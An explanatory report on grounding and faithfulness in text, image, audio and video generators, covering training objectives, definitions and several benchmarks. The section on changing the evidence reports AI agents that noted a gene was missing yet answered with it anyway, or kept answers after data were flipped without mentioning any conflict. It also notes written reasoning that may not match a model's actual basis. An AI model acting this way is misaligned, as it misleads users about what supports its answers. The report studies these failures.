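# Generative alignment for multimodal models: grounding, faithfulness and reliability in generated text, images, audio and video

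## How models generate text, images, audio and video

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, images, audio or video after training on many existing examples. Chatbots are generative models, and so are systems that turn a phrase such as "a red bicycle against a brick wall" into a picture. Researchers call each kind of data a modality. A multimodal model handles more than one, so it might describe a photograph or turn a paragraph into a video clip with speech.

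Developers first train nearly all of these systems to produce outputs that resemble the training examples. But users need more than resemblance. A café menu has to list dishes the kitchen can cook, and a contract summary can't include a clause that the contract lacks. Much of the gap between resemblance and what users need comes from what the training measures.

### A distribution over outputs

A conditional generative model represents p(y|x), the probability of each possible output y given the request x. The request is often a sentence, but it can also include a photograph, a recording, a document or the earlier part of a conversation. To produce an output, the software samples from this distribution, so the same prompt typed twice usually gives two different pictures.

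Nearly all possible arrangements of pixels look like static. Given the request "a photograph of a café menu", a well-trained model assigns static almost no probability and spreads most of it over images of chalkboards and laminated cards, with dishes down one side and prices down the other. Developers estimate this probability distribution from many pairs (x, y), such as captions and their images. They adjust the model's parameters, which may number in the billions, to lower the loss, which measures how badly the model fits the pairs.

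Developers take the training pairs from whatever sources are available to them. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, which describes the data and safeguards behind one of its image models, lists publicly available internet material among the training sources. For a model trained on such material, resembling the data means resembling what people have photographed, drawn, written and uploaded, with whatever captions they attached.

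### Predicting the next token

Language models cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produce them one at a time. If the output is the sequence y₁, y₂, …, y_T, the chain rule of probability gives

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then picks one token and adds it to the context for the next step. Most such models use the transformer, a network design whose central mechanism, attention, lets the model weigh any earlier token, however far back.

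Training runs the same computation over existing text. The loss is the average of −log p(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1}), the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. With natural logarithms, this term is 0.105 for a token given probability 0.9 and 2.303 for a token given probability 0.1.

Suppose one training example is a typed menu of 100 tokens, with the café's price list in the request, and a model gives probability 0.9 to the correct token everywhere. Its average loss is 0.105. A second model that does just as well on 99 tokens but gives only 0.1 to the correct price of the soup has an average loss of 0.127. Sampled without adjustment, the second model gets the soup price wrong nine times in ten, yet its loss is only 0.022 higher, because the objective weights every token equally, whether it is a comma or a price.

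An encoder can turn a picture or a second of sound into a sequence of discrete codes, and a model can then predict the next code as it would the next word. Han, Mubarak and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey of Generative Categories and Techniques in Multimodal Generative Models* that text and music can both be modeled this way, though judging musical structure and sound quality still requires listening.

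### Turning noise into an image, a sound or a video

Diffusion models work differently. During training, software takes a real image y and mixes it with random noise ε:

$$y_s = \sqrt{\alpha_s}\, y + \sqrt{1-\alpha_s}\; \varepsilon.$$

Here s is the noise level, and α_s runs from almost 1 (a nearly clean image) down to almost 0 (nothing but noise). The network receives the noisy image, the noise level and the request, and predicts the noise. Its loss is the squared error

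$$\lVert \varepsilon - \hat{\varepsilon}(y_s, s, x) \rVert^2,$$

averaged over many images, noise levels and draws of noise. To generate, the software starts from pure noise, has the network estimate the noise in it, removes a portion and repeats, often for a few dozen steps. Early steps tend to settle the layout and late ones the fine texture.

Flow models are closely related to diffusion models. In the common version, the training path from an image y to noise ε is a straight line, y_s = (1−s)y + sε, and the network predicts the line's direction, ε − y. Generation starts from noise and takes small steps opposite to the predicted direction until it reaches an image.

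In both cases, the prediction with the lowest squared error is an average over everything consistent with the noisy image and the caption. The network therefore learns what images with this sort of caption usually look like. Developers often use a technique called guidance to strengthen the caption's influence during sampling.

Most large image and video generators work on compressed data rather than pixels. A separate network compresses each picture into a smaller grid of numbers, the diffusion or flow model works on that grid, and a decoder turns the result back into pixels. Han and colleagues identify this compression as a separate point of failure, because it can discard details before generation begins. Small lettering could easily be lost this way.

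The same denoising method also works for sound, human motion and three-dimensional objects. For video, the network usually removes noise from all the frames of a clip together to keep them consistent with one another. Developers often build a video generator from an image generator, but tests on still frames can't measure whether a cup stays the same cup from one second to the next.

Some models combine diffusion with a transformer. The Chinese developer Qwen (2025) describes its Qwen-Image as a "20B MMDiT", a multimodal diffusion transformer with 20 billion parameters. The transformer processes text and image together and removes the noise.

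### How a low loss coexists with a wrong output

Image generators of the early 2020s were known for menus with realistic letters that didn't spell words. A chalkboard menu might have strokes of the right thickness and aligned prices, but list the soup of the day as "tomota sonp". A model with a low training loss can still produce such an image.

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. A picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has 1,048,576 of them, and turning "soup" into "sonp" changes perhaps 100, or about one in ten thousand. Since the squared error averages over the whole picture, a network can gain more by rendering the grain of the chalkboard slightly better than by getting one letter right. (Compression changes the numbers but not the point.)

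Training captions also affect how well image models render text. People who caption a photograph of a menu rarely copy out the dishes, and no model can tell from the caption "menu outside a café" alone that the second line says "leek tart". This uncertainty causes errors that no model can avoid, but training can still reward shapes that look broadly like lettering. Captions that transcribe the words remove much of the problem.

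Log loss measures how much probability a model gives to real examples, and it carries much less information about what else the model will produce. A standard argument shows this for any model scored this way. Suppose model A writes excellent menus, and model B runs A one time in ten and prints gibberish the other nine. B gives every real menu at least a tenth of the probability that A gives it, so B's loss on a whole menu exceeds A's by at most log 10, or about 2.3. If A's total loss on a 100-token menu is 200, B's is at most 202.3, which is only about 1 per cent higher even though nine in ten of B's menus are gibberish.

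Those are all ways of fitting the data imperfectly, but even a perfect fit would not be enough. A model that matched the training distribution exactly would have the lowest possible loss. It would spell every dish correctly and give the dishes believable prices, but the menu would not belong to any particular café. The output would lack grounding, meaning support from identified evidence such as the kitchen's actual list, and it might lack faithfulness, meaning agreement with what the user had in mind. Training a bigger network on more of the same pairs doesn't supply the missing list.

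Nonsense spelling is becoming a dated example of how image models fail at text. In *GPT Image 2.6 vs Seedream 5.5 vs Nano Banana* (2026), the design-software company Linearity gave five current image models the same request for a festival poster with two exact lines of text. Two models drew both lines with every character correct, and the other three returned an illustration without any words. This evidence is anecdotal and doesn't rank the models, because Linearity ran each model once, sells a product in which users type the text themselves, and notes that one of the three has drawn poster text for it on other prompts. A check for odd-looking letters would still miss this error, since a wordless picture of a sunset over water looks natural.

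### Two meanings of "alignment"

Researchers use the word "alignment" for two quite different things, sometimes in the same paper.

One is matching the representations of different modalities. The best-known example is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has two encoders, one that turns an image into a list of numbers (a vector) and one that does the same for a caption. Training takes a batch of N images with their N captions and compares every image with every caption. For image i with vector u_i and captions with vectors v_1, …, v_N, the loss is

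$$-\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(u_i, v_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(u_i, v_j)/\tau)},$$

where sim is the cosine similarity of two vectors and τ is a scaling constant. A matching term runs from captions to images. Lowering the loss pulls each image towards its own caption and pushes it away from the other N−1. Liang (2026), in *A Vision for Multisensory Intelligence*, has this sense in mind when he writes of aligning heterogeneous signals, and he counts such cross-modal contrastive learning among the training signals that data in several modalities make possible.

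After training, CLIP gives a photograph of a menu and the words "a café menu" similar vectors. Some image generators use CLIP's text encoder to represent the prompt, and the CLIPScore metric uses the similarity between vectors to grade finished images. But the training objective requires only enough detail to distinguish the right caption from the others in the batch. If no other caption describes the same menu with a different soup, the loss doesn't require the vector to record which soup was on the menu.

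The other meaning of alignment is making a model's outputs serve people. Han and colleagues use the word this way for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank a model's outputs and developers train the model towards the ones that rank well. Elsewhere in the same survey, they also write of "aligning modalities", in CLIP's sense. A system can do very well on one kind of alignment and badly on the other. For example, its encoder may match pictures to captions very well while its generator invents the dishes it describes.

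"Generative alignment" isn't a settled technical term. From here on, this report uses it to mean that generated text, images, audio and video are supported by evidence, do what the user meant, and do so reliably when the request is complicated.

### Current systems

Image generators have recently begun to reason before they draw. OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0 on 21 April 2026 (*Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.0*, 2026). According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is a breakthrough that could fundamentally reshape graphic generation*, how long the model reasons depends on the mode, and it can search the web while reasoning. Google's Nano Banana Pro has the same core capability. For the café menu, such a model could look up the dishes before drawing them, adding evidence that the prompt lacked.

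The methods above are the field's known building blocks, but outsiders can't say exactly how OpenAI and Google have combined them in their image models. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* (2026) reports that OpenAI declined to say whether Images 2.0 uses diffusion, next-token prediction or a hybrid. Google DeepMind's *Nano Banana* page describes its image models only as "built on Gemini", Google's general-purpose model family.

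OpenAI's Images 2.6 followed on 4 November 2026. It gives developers a setting that controls how much the model plans a scene before generating it, separate from the setting for visual detail (Mediasat, *OpenAI’s new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs*, 2026). OpenAI recommends more planning for images with many elements or constraints. The finished picture may not follow the plan, and Han and colleagues conclude from the studies they review that plans of this kind need testing in the final output.

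OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports 4 billion images generated a week across ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and the company's API. Eight weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) reported more than 3 billion but didn't mention Codex, so the two counts may not cover quite the same thing. Both figures are the company's own. At 4 billion images a week, a fault in one image per thousand would mean 4 million faulty images.

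Video generators now produce sound along with the picture. Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, announced on 5 November, makes clips of up to 15 seconds (Nangia, *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, 2026). Mediasat's *Google launches Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, cuts video generation price by 30%* (2026) describes tighter lip-sync and separate control over each speaker. Google acknowledges that the model still struggles with fast sports action, rapid script changes and complex physics. The same month, Google opened Genie 4 to some subscribers. Google's *The latest AI news we announced in November 2026* (2026) describes Genie 4 as producing continuous worlds rather than fixed clips, at 24 frames per second and with sound, which a user can alter by typing while they run.

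Models also increasingly accept a mix of modalities as input. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni* page advertises the creation of "anything from anything", starting with video, and a request to Omni 1.2 Flash can combine text with reference images, short motion clips and audio cues. However, a model may not use everything it is given. Liang describes "modality collapse", in which a model relies on one dominant kind of input and ignores the information in the rest.

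Newer releases aim for accuracy in narrower settings. Google has moved its Google Pics editor to Nano Banana 2.1, and Tamindir's *Google Pics, Görselleri Düzenlerken Artık Daha Az Hata Yapacak* reports Google's claim that the model makes fewer unwanted changes to the parts of a photograph that the user left alone. TEXTUR 1, an image model for clothing catalogues, was released on 2 December 2026. In the press release, *Fashion production enters its next generation* (2026), Black Forest Labs and Graswald AI, which are selling the model, say that general-purpose models misrepresent products by altering a fabric's weave or distorting a logo. They also report a blind evaluation in which people preferred TEXTUR 1 for accuracy in 68 per cent of comparisons with other models. This evaluation does not measure how often the model's images match the actual garments.

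## What alignment asks of an output beyond plausibility

Suppose a café owner gives an image generator tomorrow's dishes and prices and asks for a chalkboard menu. The picture can succeed or fail in several separate ways, which everyday words like "accurate" and "good" don't distinguish.

Plausibility is how much an output looks, reads or sounds like the data the model trained on. A plausible image of a menu could pass for a photograph of a real one. Evidence is anything a person can check the output against, such as the owner's list in this example, a document, a recording, a reference picture or an established fact. An output is grounded when identified evidence supports what it states or shows.

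Factual accuracy means that what an output states or shows is true of the world, whether or not anyone supplied evidence. Grounding and factual accuracy usually go together, but either can occur alone. A menu that copies last week's soup price from the owner's list is grounded but wrong. If the model ignores the list and happens to guess today's price, the menu is accurate without being grounded.

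Some experiments deliberately separate plausibility from grounding. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) uses 469 pictures of everyday objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry. The correct answer is "blue" if the model has to name the colour in the picture and "red" if it has to name the usual colour of strawberries. Grounded answers can also be absurd. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) describes giving a small language model medical evidence with "toaster" in place of the treatment, so the supplied text would fully support an answer recommending the toaster. After about six mentions, the model's internal states consistently represented "toaster" as a real medical intervention.

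Prompt adherence means the output matches the words of the request. Faithfulness means it matches what the user meant, including what they left unsaid. If a restaurant owner asks for a menu in "big letters" and the letters are so big that half the dishes don't fit, the menu adheres to the prompt but isn't faithful. If the owner types "leak tart" and the menu says "leek tart", it is faithful but doesn't adhere to the prompt.

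Reliability is how often a generator's outputs meet all the requirements together, across repeated runs, reworded prompts and harder requests, so it can't be judged from one picture. A generator that gets a menu's dishes right nine times in ten and the prices right nine times in ten may get both right only eight times in ten. Trustworthiness means that users have good reason to rely on an output because they can know its limits and origin. A flawless menu is still not trustworthy if the owner has no way to tell it from a faulty one.

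### Four cases

| Case | Plausible | Grounded | Factually accurate | Adheres to the prompt | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A handsome chart with wrong values, drawn from a table the user supplied | Yes | No, the bars contradict the table | No | Partly: right kind of chart, wrong data | No |
| A correct, correctly labelled diagram of a liver, when the user asked for a kidney | Yes | Yes, anatomy references support it | Yes | No | No |
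| A well-drawn dragon, requested with no further details | Yes | Doesn't apply, there is nothing to check it against | Doesn't apply | Yes | Probably, though only the user can say |
| A realistic news photograph of a meeting that never happened, exactly as requested | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |

All four outputs would pass a test that checked only plausibility. The chart is probably the most dangerous to the person who asked for it, because its error is invisible without the table, whereas anyone who reads the liver's label will notice the mistake.

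The photograph fully satisfies the person who requested it, but it misleads a reader who takes it as a record of a real meeting. A provenance mark, which records how a file was made, could give that reader a reason for caution without changing the scene.

A hallucination is content that is presented as fact, or as drawn from a source, but that the evidence does not support. The photograph is a hallucination if it appears on a news page, but not if it appears in clearly labelled satire. The chart is a hallucination because it presents its values as the user's own data.

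### Changing the evidence

A correct output doesn't prove that the model used the evidence. If a café owner's list prices the soup at £6, and most cafés charge £6, a model writing the menu could get the price right without using the list. A simple check is to change the listed price to £9 and run the model again. If the menu still shows £6, the earlier price didn't come from the list.

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, give a formal version of this test. They study AI agents, programs that plan an analysis and run code, as the agents answer questions about biological datasets. For each question, a statistic fixed in advance determines which answer the data support. Zhang and Li then edit the data in three ways:

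- A null edit preserves the supported answer, for example by shuffling the order of cells and genes.
- A withdrawal removes the support, for example by deleting the gene in question.
- A flip makes the data support a different answer, for example by swapping two genes.

Let a(E) be the agent's answer on the original data E, and c* the correct answer. Let E_w be the data after withdrawal, E_f the data after the flip, and c′ the answer that the flipped data support. Evidence-grounded accuracy is

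$$\mathrm{EGA} = \Pr\big[a(E)=c^{*} \,\wedge\, \big(a(E_w)\neq a(E) \vee \mathrm{flag}(E_w)\big) \,\wedge\, a(E_f)=c'\big],$$

where "flag" means that the agent states that the data don't support an answer. An agent therefore gets credit for a correct answer only if it also reacts when the evidence disappears and follows the evidence when it reverses.

Reading the agent's working more closely can't replace edits to the data. Any single run could come, step for step, from an agent that would change its answer if the data were flipped or from one that wouldn't. A grader who sees only the original run has to give both agents the same score.

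On 18 questions about single-cell biology, agents built on Anthropic's Claude models answered 95 per cent correctly with data and 83 per cent correctly without any. Their evidence-grounded accuracy was 41 per cent. In one run, the agent noted that the gene PECAM1 was missing from the dataset and answered PECAM1 anyway. Most runs that kept the old answer after the data were flipped never mentioned a conflict, so they gave no sign that they distrusted the data for contradicting known biology, as a scientist might reasonably do.

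Zhang and Li then replaced the gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the tasks. The share of runs that followed flipped evidence rose from 58 to 93 per cent, which suggests that the agents could analyse the data but had often relied on remembered biology instead. The percentages may not carry over to other work, because the set has only eighteen questions and their multiple-choice format lets an agent reach an answer by elimination. The method should carry over more easily. Deswal (2026), in *EviScope*, applies it to language models by holding a question fixed while adding, removing or contradicting its evidence, or adding distractions. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.944 on a joint measure of success but answered 5 per cent of the cases in which the evidence conflicted.

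*Search-G1* (2026) points out that when someone replaces the key fact, an unchanged answer is evidence of weak dependence on that fact, but a changed answer is harder to interpret. The model may have reasoned from the new fact, copied nearby words or broken down. Passing the test also doesn't make an output true, since a model that recommends the toaster passes easily. Image generators produce a different picture on every run, so a tester has to compare the effect of an edit with the variation between runs on unchanged evidence, as Zhang and Li did for their agents.

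### The argument from plausibility

The case for asking more of generated outputs can be set out in four steps:

1. Training rewards a model for outputs that resemble its training data.
2. Resemblance doesn't guarantee that evidence supports an output, or that the output agrees with what the user meant.
3. Many uses depend on both.
4. So for those uses, plausibility is not enough.

Huang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models*, define generative models in much the same terms as step 1. But step 1 is too strong for many finished products, because developers often train a model further on people's preferences or on tasks with checkable answers, which can favour the correct price over the likely one. The step is safe only as a claim about the initial training. The conclusion still holds, because it is only that something besides resemblance is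 also needed.

Step 2 needs only one counterexample, and a typical menu that belongs to no particular café is enough. For ordinary cases, a defender of plausibility could fairly reply that most training data is roughly right, so plausible outputs will mostly be right too.

Plausibility can stand in for evidence in typical cases, but it often fails in unusual ones. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models that answer questions about pictures. It used 554 pairs of pictures, each with an ordinary subject and an edited version, such as a rabbit with four ears. The models averaged 91.6 per cent on the ordinary pictures and 49.5 per cent on the edited ones, while people scored 98.9 and 97.5 per cent. Of the models' errors on edited pictures, 77 per cent gave the usual count. With an ordinary rabbit, "two" is right whether or not the model uses the picture, so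 a correct answer there doesn't show that the model would notice an unusual one. That limits how useful the model is as a check, because people often check evidence when a case might not be typical.

Step 3 applies to many uses, but not all. Someone looking for a background pattern may have no evidence to offer and no intention more specific than "something blue". Someone who wants a chart, a contract summary or a product photograph does have evidence or a more specific intention.

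### Scale, fiction and preference

Some evidence supports the objection that larger models trained on more data will close the gap. In most of the open-weight model families that Alzahrani and colleagues tested, larger models did better on the edited pictures. But Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, which scored highest on ordinary pictures at 96.9 per cent, scored only 47.5 per cent on edited ones, where the best open model reached 64.6 per cent. These tests ran with extended reasoning switched off, and switching it on in four models added 3.8 points on average.

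Zhang and Li's results also count against the objection. Two agents, running Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, answered every original question correctly but had the lowest evidence-grounded accuracy, at 31 and 33 per cent. The agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 answered the fewest original questions correctly but had the highest evidence-grounded accuracy, at 56 per cent. With only six agents, this pattern isn't statistically significant, and part of Haiku's lead came from changing its answers without saying that evidence was missing. The results therefore show that a high score for correct answers doesn't guarantee grounding, but not that better models are worse grounded.

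Making a model larger also can't supply the café's missing list of dishes. If a model looks the list up online, the improvement comes from the new evidence, not from the model's size.

Fictional outputs need grounding when the user supplies a script or character sheet, because these are evidence too. They don't need factual accuracy, and Han and colleagues likewise distinguish adherence to a fictional prompt from truth about the world. But if an illustrator uploads a character sheet showing a green dragon with a torn left wing, a later panel with the right wing torn contradicts it. The requirement doesn't apply only when there is no brief at all, and even then the dragon should be what the user had in mind.

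Invented worlds may be a harder test than real ones. In *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?*, Lei, Pu and colleagues (2026) wrote three prompts for each of 1,092 scenarios. The first followed a real law, such as one from physics or biology. The second altered the law and described the visible result. The third altered the law but left the model to work out the result. Another model, used as a judge, rated the images from 0 to 1. Google's Nano Banana Pro scored 0.93, 0.76 and 0.67 on the three kinds of prompt, and Qwen-Image scored 0.80, 0.38 and 0.23.

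All 14 generators did worse under altered laws, so a storyteller who sets out the rules of a world can't count on the image to follow them. The middle score is the fairer measure of grounding, because the last prompt also requires deduction. The exact sizes of the drops are uncertain, because some of these generators now have successors and the judges agreed less well with people on the altered worlds. Scores from a second judge model showed much the same pattern, though.

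Developers still need to check outputs against their sources, even if they aim to satisfy user preference. Another objection is that people prefer correct charts and faithful pictures, so preference is the only target developers need. This is nearly right if "prefer" means what users would choose with full knowledge of the facts, but somebody still has to check the chart against the table to find out what that choice would be. The objection fails if "prefer" means what people pick when they see two outputs side by side, because they can't tell which of two attractive charts has the right values just by looking at them.

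Ratings also depend on what raters are asked and who is asked. Han and colleagues discuss an evaluation in which people preferred the results of Magic3D, a generator of three-dimensional objects, to those of an earlier system in 61.7 per cent of comparisons. The raters were choosing for realism and detail, so the result doesn't establish that Magic3D followed the prompts better. Similarly, the survey finds that training on preferences does not necessarily make outputs more relevant to the text. The person who requested the false news photograph may be entirely satisfied with it, but that person's rating would not reflect the views of its readers.

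### Other ways of dividing the subject

Researchers have no agreed definition of "generative alignment", and they also use the terms within it in different ways. In the October 2026 revision of their survey, Han and colleagues organise evaluation around three axes, which they don't claim are exhaustive. They call an output faithful if it follows the prompt, any reference material and any stated limits. Compositionality is whether the output combines the requested things, attributes and relations correctly. Robustness is whether a good result stays good after a particular change, such as a rewording.

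Their definition of faithfulness covers both prompt adherence and grounding. This is simpler, but it counts the wrong chart and the unwanted liver as the same kind of failure, when a developer would want to know that the chart contradicts the data and the liver contradicts the request. Compositionality helps locate errors in responses to complicated requests, but under the definitions above such an error is a failure of prompt adherence, and usually of faithfulness as well.

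Robustness is narrower than reliability, because a system can be consistently bad. Huang and colleagues measure the robustness of image generators by comparing CLIPScores (image-text similarity) before and after small changes to the prompt:

$$\left(1-\frac{|\mathrm{CLIPScore}_{\text{original}}-\mathrm{CLIPScore}_{\text{changed}}|}{\mathrm{CLIPScore}_{\text{original}}}\right)\times 100.$$

The eight tested generators, which are now old, scored between 92.98 and 94.77. A generator could score close to 100 even if it drew the same liver for every wording of "kidney".

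This measure belongs to TrustGen, a set of trustworthiness tests built by Huang and colleagues. The project's website, *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundational Models*, lists seven dimensions: truthfulness, safety, fairness, privacy, robustness, machine ethics and advanced AI risk. Several of these concern harms that grounding and faithfulness don't address. For example, a perfectly grounded picture could still expose someone's bank details. TrustGen also treats trustworthiness as depending on context, since a classroom and a medical school need different things from a model.

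The two schemes differ most over truth. TrustGen describes truthfulness in general as giving accurate, factual and unbiased information, but for image generators it defines truthfulness as following the user's query precisely. It tests this by asking a vision model yes-or-no questions about whether the requested elements appear. This measures prompt adherence, so the photograph of the meeting that never happened could get full marks for truthfulness.

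The meaning of "faithfulness" is no more settled. The NeurIPS workshop *Grounded and Faithful Vision-Language Models for Real-World Deployment* connects it with visual and physical reality, and its organisers want developers to build it in from the start rather than optimise for it afterwards. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) applies the word to the reasoning a model writes out before answering. In that sense, a model could answer correctly and still be unfaithful if its written reasoning doesn't match the image.

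## What the user wants and what the prompt says

A prompt records only part of what the user meant. A café owner who types "a poster for our soup night" has given an image generator six words. The finished poster involves hundreds of decisions, and the model has to make every one that the owner didn't. The details fall into four groups:

- Stated requirements are in the words. The output has to be a poster, and it has to be about soup and an evening event.
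- Implied requirements follow from the purpose, although nobody typed them. The poster needs the café's name, the date and the time, in letters that people can read from across the street.
- Free choices are details where the owner would accept almost anything, such as the colour of the bowl.
- Objections are things the owner would reject on sight. An invented date is one, and bacon in the soup is another if the café is vegetarian.

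The same detail can belong to different groups for different users. For example, the bowl's colour is no longer a free choice if the café is known for its blue crockery. A model also can't fully infer some implied requirements. A capable model can work out that the poster needs a date, but not which date. If it prints "Thursday, 7 pm", the poster looks more finished than one with a blank space, but it is worse because the model made up the date.

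### How much the missing words matter

Choi, Son and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Leave Unsaid*, measured how leaving details out of questions about images affects models' answers. They started with 86,052 questions that people had posted with images on nine Korean websites, and kept 653. GPT-5.1 rewrote each question to state the details that the asker had relied on the image to show, and three people checked the rewrites. A judge model then scored the answers to both versions against a checklist.

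GPT-5 scored 48.0 per cent on the original questions and 57.6 per cent on the rewritten ones. The much smaller GPT-5-Nano rose from 21.2 to 43.0 per cent. The low starting scores partly reflect the removal of questions that strong models already answered well, so the change between versions is the more useful figure. A question like "How do I do this?" contains no specific terms to search for, and web search didn't close the gap. GPT-5 with search scored 55.6 per cent on the original questions, still below its score on the rewritten questions without search.

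These gains probably overstate the effect of unclear intent, because the rewrites did more than state what the asker meant. One person posted an image and asked, "Are there more besides those 3 baby dragons?" The rewrite named the game, Genshin Impact, and the character who hands out the quest. A model answering the original has to recognise the game, which tests its knowledge. In a pilot with 100 English questions, the gains were only 3.2 to 6.6 points, and GPT-5-Nano, which had gained the most in Korean, gained the least.

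Still, the missing information was often in the picture. An image generator with a six-word prompt usually has nothing comparable to look at.

### Figures of speech

A prompt can also mislead a model through the words it contains. Given "The island was shaped like a fat dragon standing up", a reader pictures an island, but an image generator may draw a dragon. Ma, Yang and Chen (2026), in *Presence Is Not Faithfulness*, call this error figurative vehicle intrusion. In linguistics, the island is the tenor (the thing described) and the dragon is the vehicle (the thing it is compared to).

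Ma and colleagues collected 1,930 figurative prompts in Chinese, English, Japanese and Arabic, and gave a sample of 193 to five image generators. For each image, GPT-5.5 answered four multiple-choice questions: whether the tenor is present, whether the vehicle has stayed out of the scene as an object, whether the scene makes sense, and whether the figurative meaning comes across. Each answer earns between 0 and 3 points, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the total is

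$$\text{V-Score} = 100\,(0.3\,q_{\text{tenor}} + 0.3\,q_{\text{vehicle}} + 0.2\,q_{\text{scene}} + 0.2\,q_{\text{meaning}}).$$

All five generators averaged between 77 and 80, but an image with an unmistakable dragon still scores 70 if it gets full marks on the other questions. On the vehicle question alone, only 33.6 per cent of images got full marks, and 57.9 per cent got 0 or 1. DALL-E 2, which dates from 2022, got full marks on that question slightly more often than Google's Nano Banana Pro, so better image quality doesn't seem to have helped much with this error.

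A check for everything the prompt mentions can't detect it, because the dragon raises the image's score. Ma and colleagues ran such a check, modelled on a method called TIFA, on 200 of the images. It gave 168 of them full marks, and its scores had almost no correlation with the V-Scores (−0.04).

Twelve people also rated 30 images on the same four questions, and their average scores had a rank correlation of 0.94 with GPT-5.5's. This is good evidence that GPT-5.5 rates the images much as people do, though the sample is small. It doesn't test whether the questions and their weights capture what the person who wrote the sentence would want.

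In advertising, reading a prompt literally is often a mistake. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Blending Concepts*, gathered 1,500 visual metaphors from Pinterest, such as a cigarette whose shadow is shaped like a handgun. Each came with two prompts, one that gave only the idea and one that described the picture. In one metaphor, business professionals replace the toys in a claw machine. The generator Z-Image filled the machine with ordinary toy balls, which made a plausible claw machine but lost the metaphor.

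The best of the 11 generators, GPT Image 1.5, passed 85.4 per cent of the multiple-choice checks when it had only the idea and 88.5 per cent when it had the description. With the description, Z-Image's score rose from 72.4 to 85.9 per cent. The generators had the most trouble with metaphors in which one thing replaces another, as in the claw machine. They produced that structure 18.9 per cent of the time, compared with 69.2 per cent for metaphors that place two things side by side. The size of that gap is uncertain because the judge model's judgements matched people's less closely on structure than on the other checks.

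The picture of the island should leave out the dragon, but the picture of the cigarette has to include the handgun, so no rule about which nouns to draw works for both. The right image depends on whether the user is illustrating a story or designing an advertisement, and a short prompt may not include that information.

### Filling gaps by default

The simplest way to fill a gap is to let the model's training decide. If z stands for everything the user has in mind, a model that fits its data well samples from

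$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z),$$

which is a mixture over all the things that people who type x tend to want.

Suppose 70 per cent of people who ask for "a breakfast plate" want eggs and toast, and three other groups of 10 per cent each want a breakfast from a different cuisine. A model that samples in these proportions gives 52 per cent of users the right breakfast on average. A model that always draws eggs and toast gives 70 per cent the right one, but the other 30 per cent never get what they want, however many times they try. Real generators may be closer to the second model. In *CulturalFrames*, Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) found that repeated images from the same prompt generally varied little and tended to share the same faults.

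### Filling gaps by rewriting the prompt

Many systems use a language model to expand the user's short prompt before it reaches the image generator. *Lens* (2026), which describes a text-to-image model, includes the developers' instruction to the language model. It allows the language model to add reasonable visual details that make the scene concrete, but not to change anything the user described, introduce important new objects or ask questions. These rules are sensible for a landscape, but for the soup poster they force the language model to either invent the date or leave it out.

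*Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) reports that many prompt rewriters add redundant or invented details that drift from the user's intent. Its own rewriter reasons about what the user meant before adding anything. It also handles requests such as "add a title" that don't give the wording, although the title still has to be invented.

A rewriter that works only with text can also distort a clear request. *Seeing is Believing* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "a glass of water turned upside down", which a rewriter may expand into a fluent description of water hanging in mid-air. When another prompt, for an aquarium "scaled to the size of a coffee table", was rewritten, the resulting picture included a coffee table.

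FaithRewriter learns from images of such mistakes. During training, an image generator produces an image from the rewritten prompt, and a second model checks the image, identifies what went wrong and revises the prompt. The generator then produces a new image from the revision. The system keeps the pair of prompts only if the new image fixes the error, preserves the original request and adds no new faults. A small language model learns from these pairs to prefer the better rewrite, so it doesn't need to generate images when people use it.

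Images from the original test prompts scored 62.1 with Gemini as the judge. When an untrained Llama model rewrote the prompts, the score fell to 55.0. It also fell with two other judge models, although Liu and colleagues write that every rewriting method beat the original prompts. FaithRewriter training raised the Llama model's score to 63.3, and a version built on Qwen3 reached 74.8. But when 62 people ranked images by how faithfully they followed the prompt, they put the untrained Llama rewrites above the original prompts. Better-looking pictures may have swayed them, or the judge models' questions may have missed something that people noticed.

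These scores have a bigger limitation as a measure of intent. The test prompts are long and detailed, and the questions check details in them. A model wrote the prompts, so there was no user with an unstated wish. The experiment is evidence that a trained rewriter can keep a request intact, but not that it can guess what people leave out.

Rewriting seems to help most when it targets a known ambiguity. Ma and colleagues had an agent identify the tenor and vehicle of a metaphor before the image was generated, which raised the average V-Score by 7.9 points. A general warning against unsupported content raised it by 1.3 points and left results on the vehicle question almost unchanged. When a system hides the rewritten prompt, though, the user has to infer any wrong guess from the image and can't correct it directly.

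### Asking the user

The obvious way to get the date of the soup night is to ask the user. *Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty* (Hahn, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) presents three agents that do this. A language model first converts the prompt into a "belief graph", which lists the things that might appear in the picture, their attributes and the relations between them. Each item has probabilities and an importance score, and the user can edit the graph directly.

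One agent asks about the item with the highest product of importance and entropy. Entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, is high when the probability is spread evenly over many options. If the soup night is equally likely to fall on any of seven days, its entropy is 2.81 with base-2 logarithms, and an importance of 0.9 gives a score of 2.5. Eight equally likely bowl colours have a higher entropy of 3, but an importance of 0.1 gives a score of 0.3, so the agent asks about the day.

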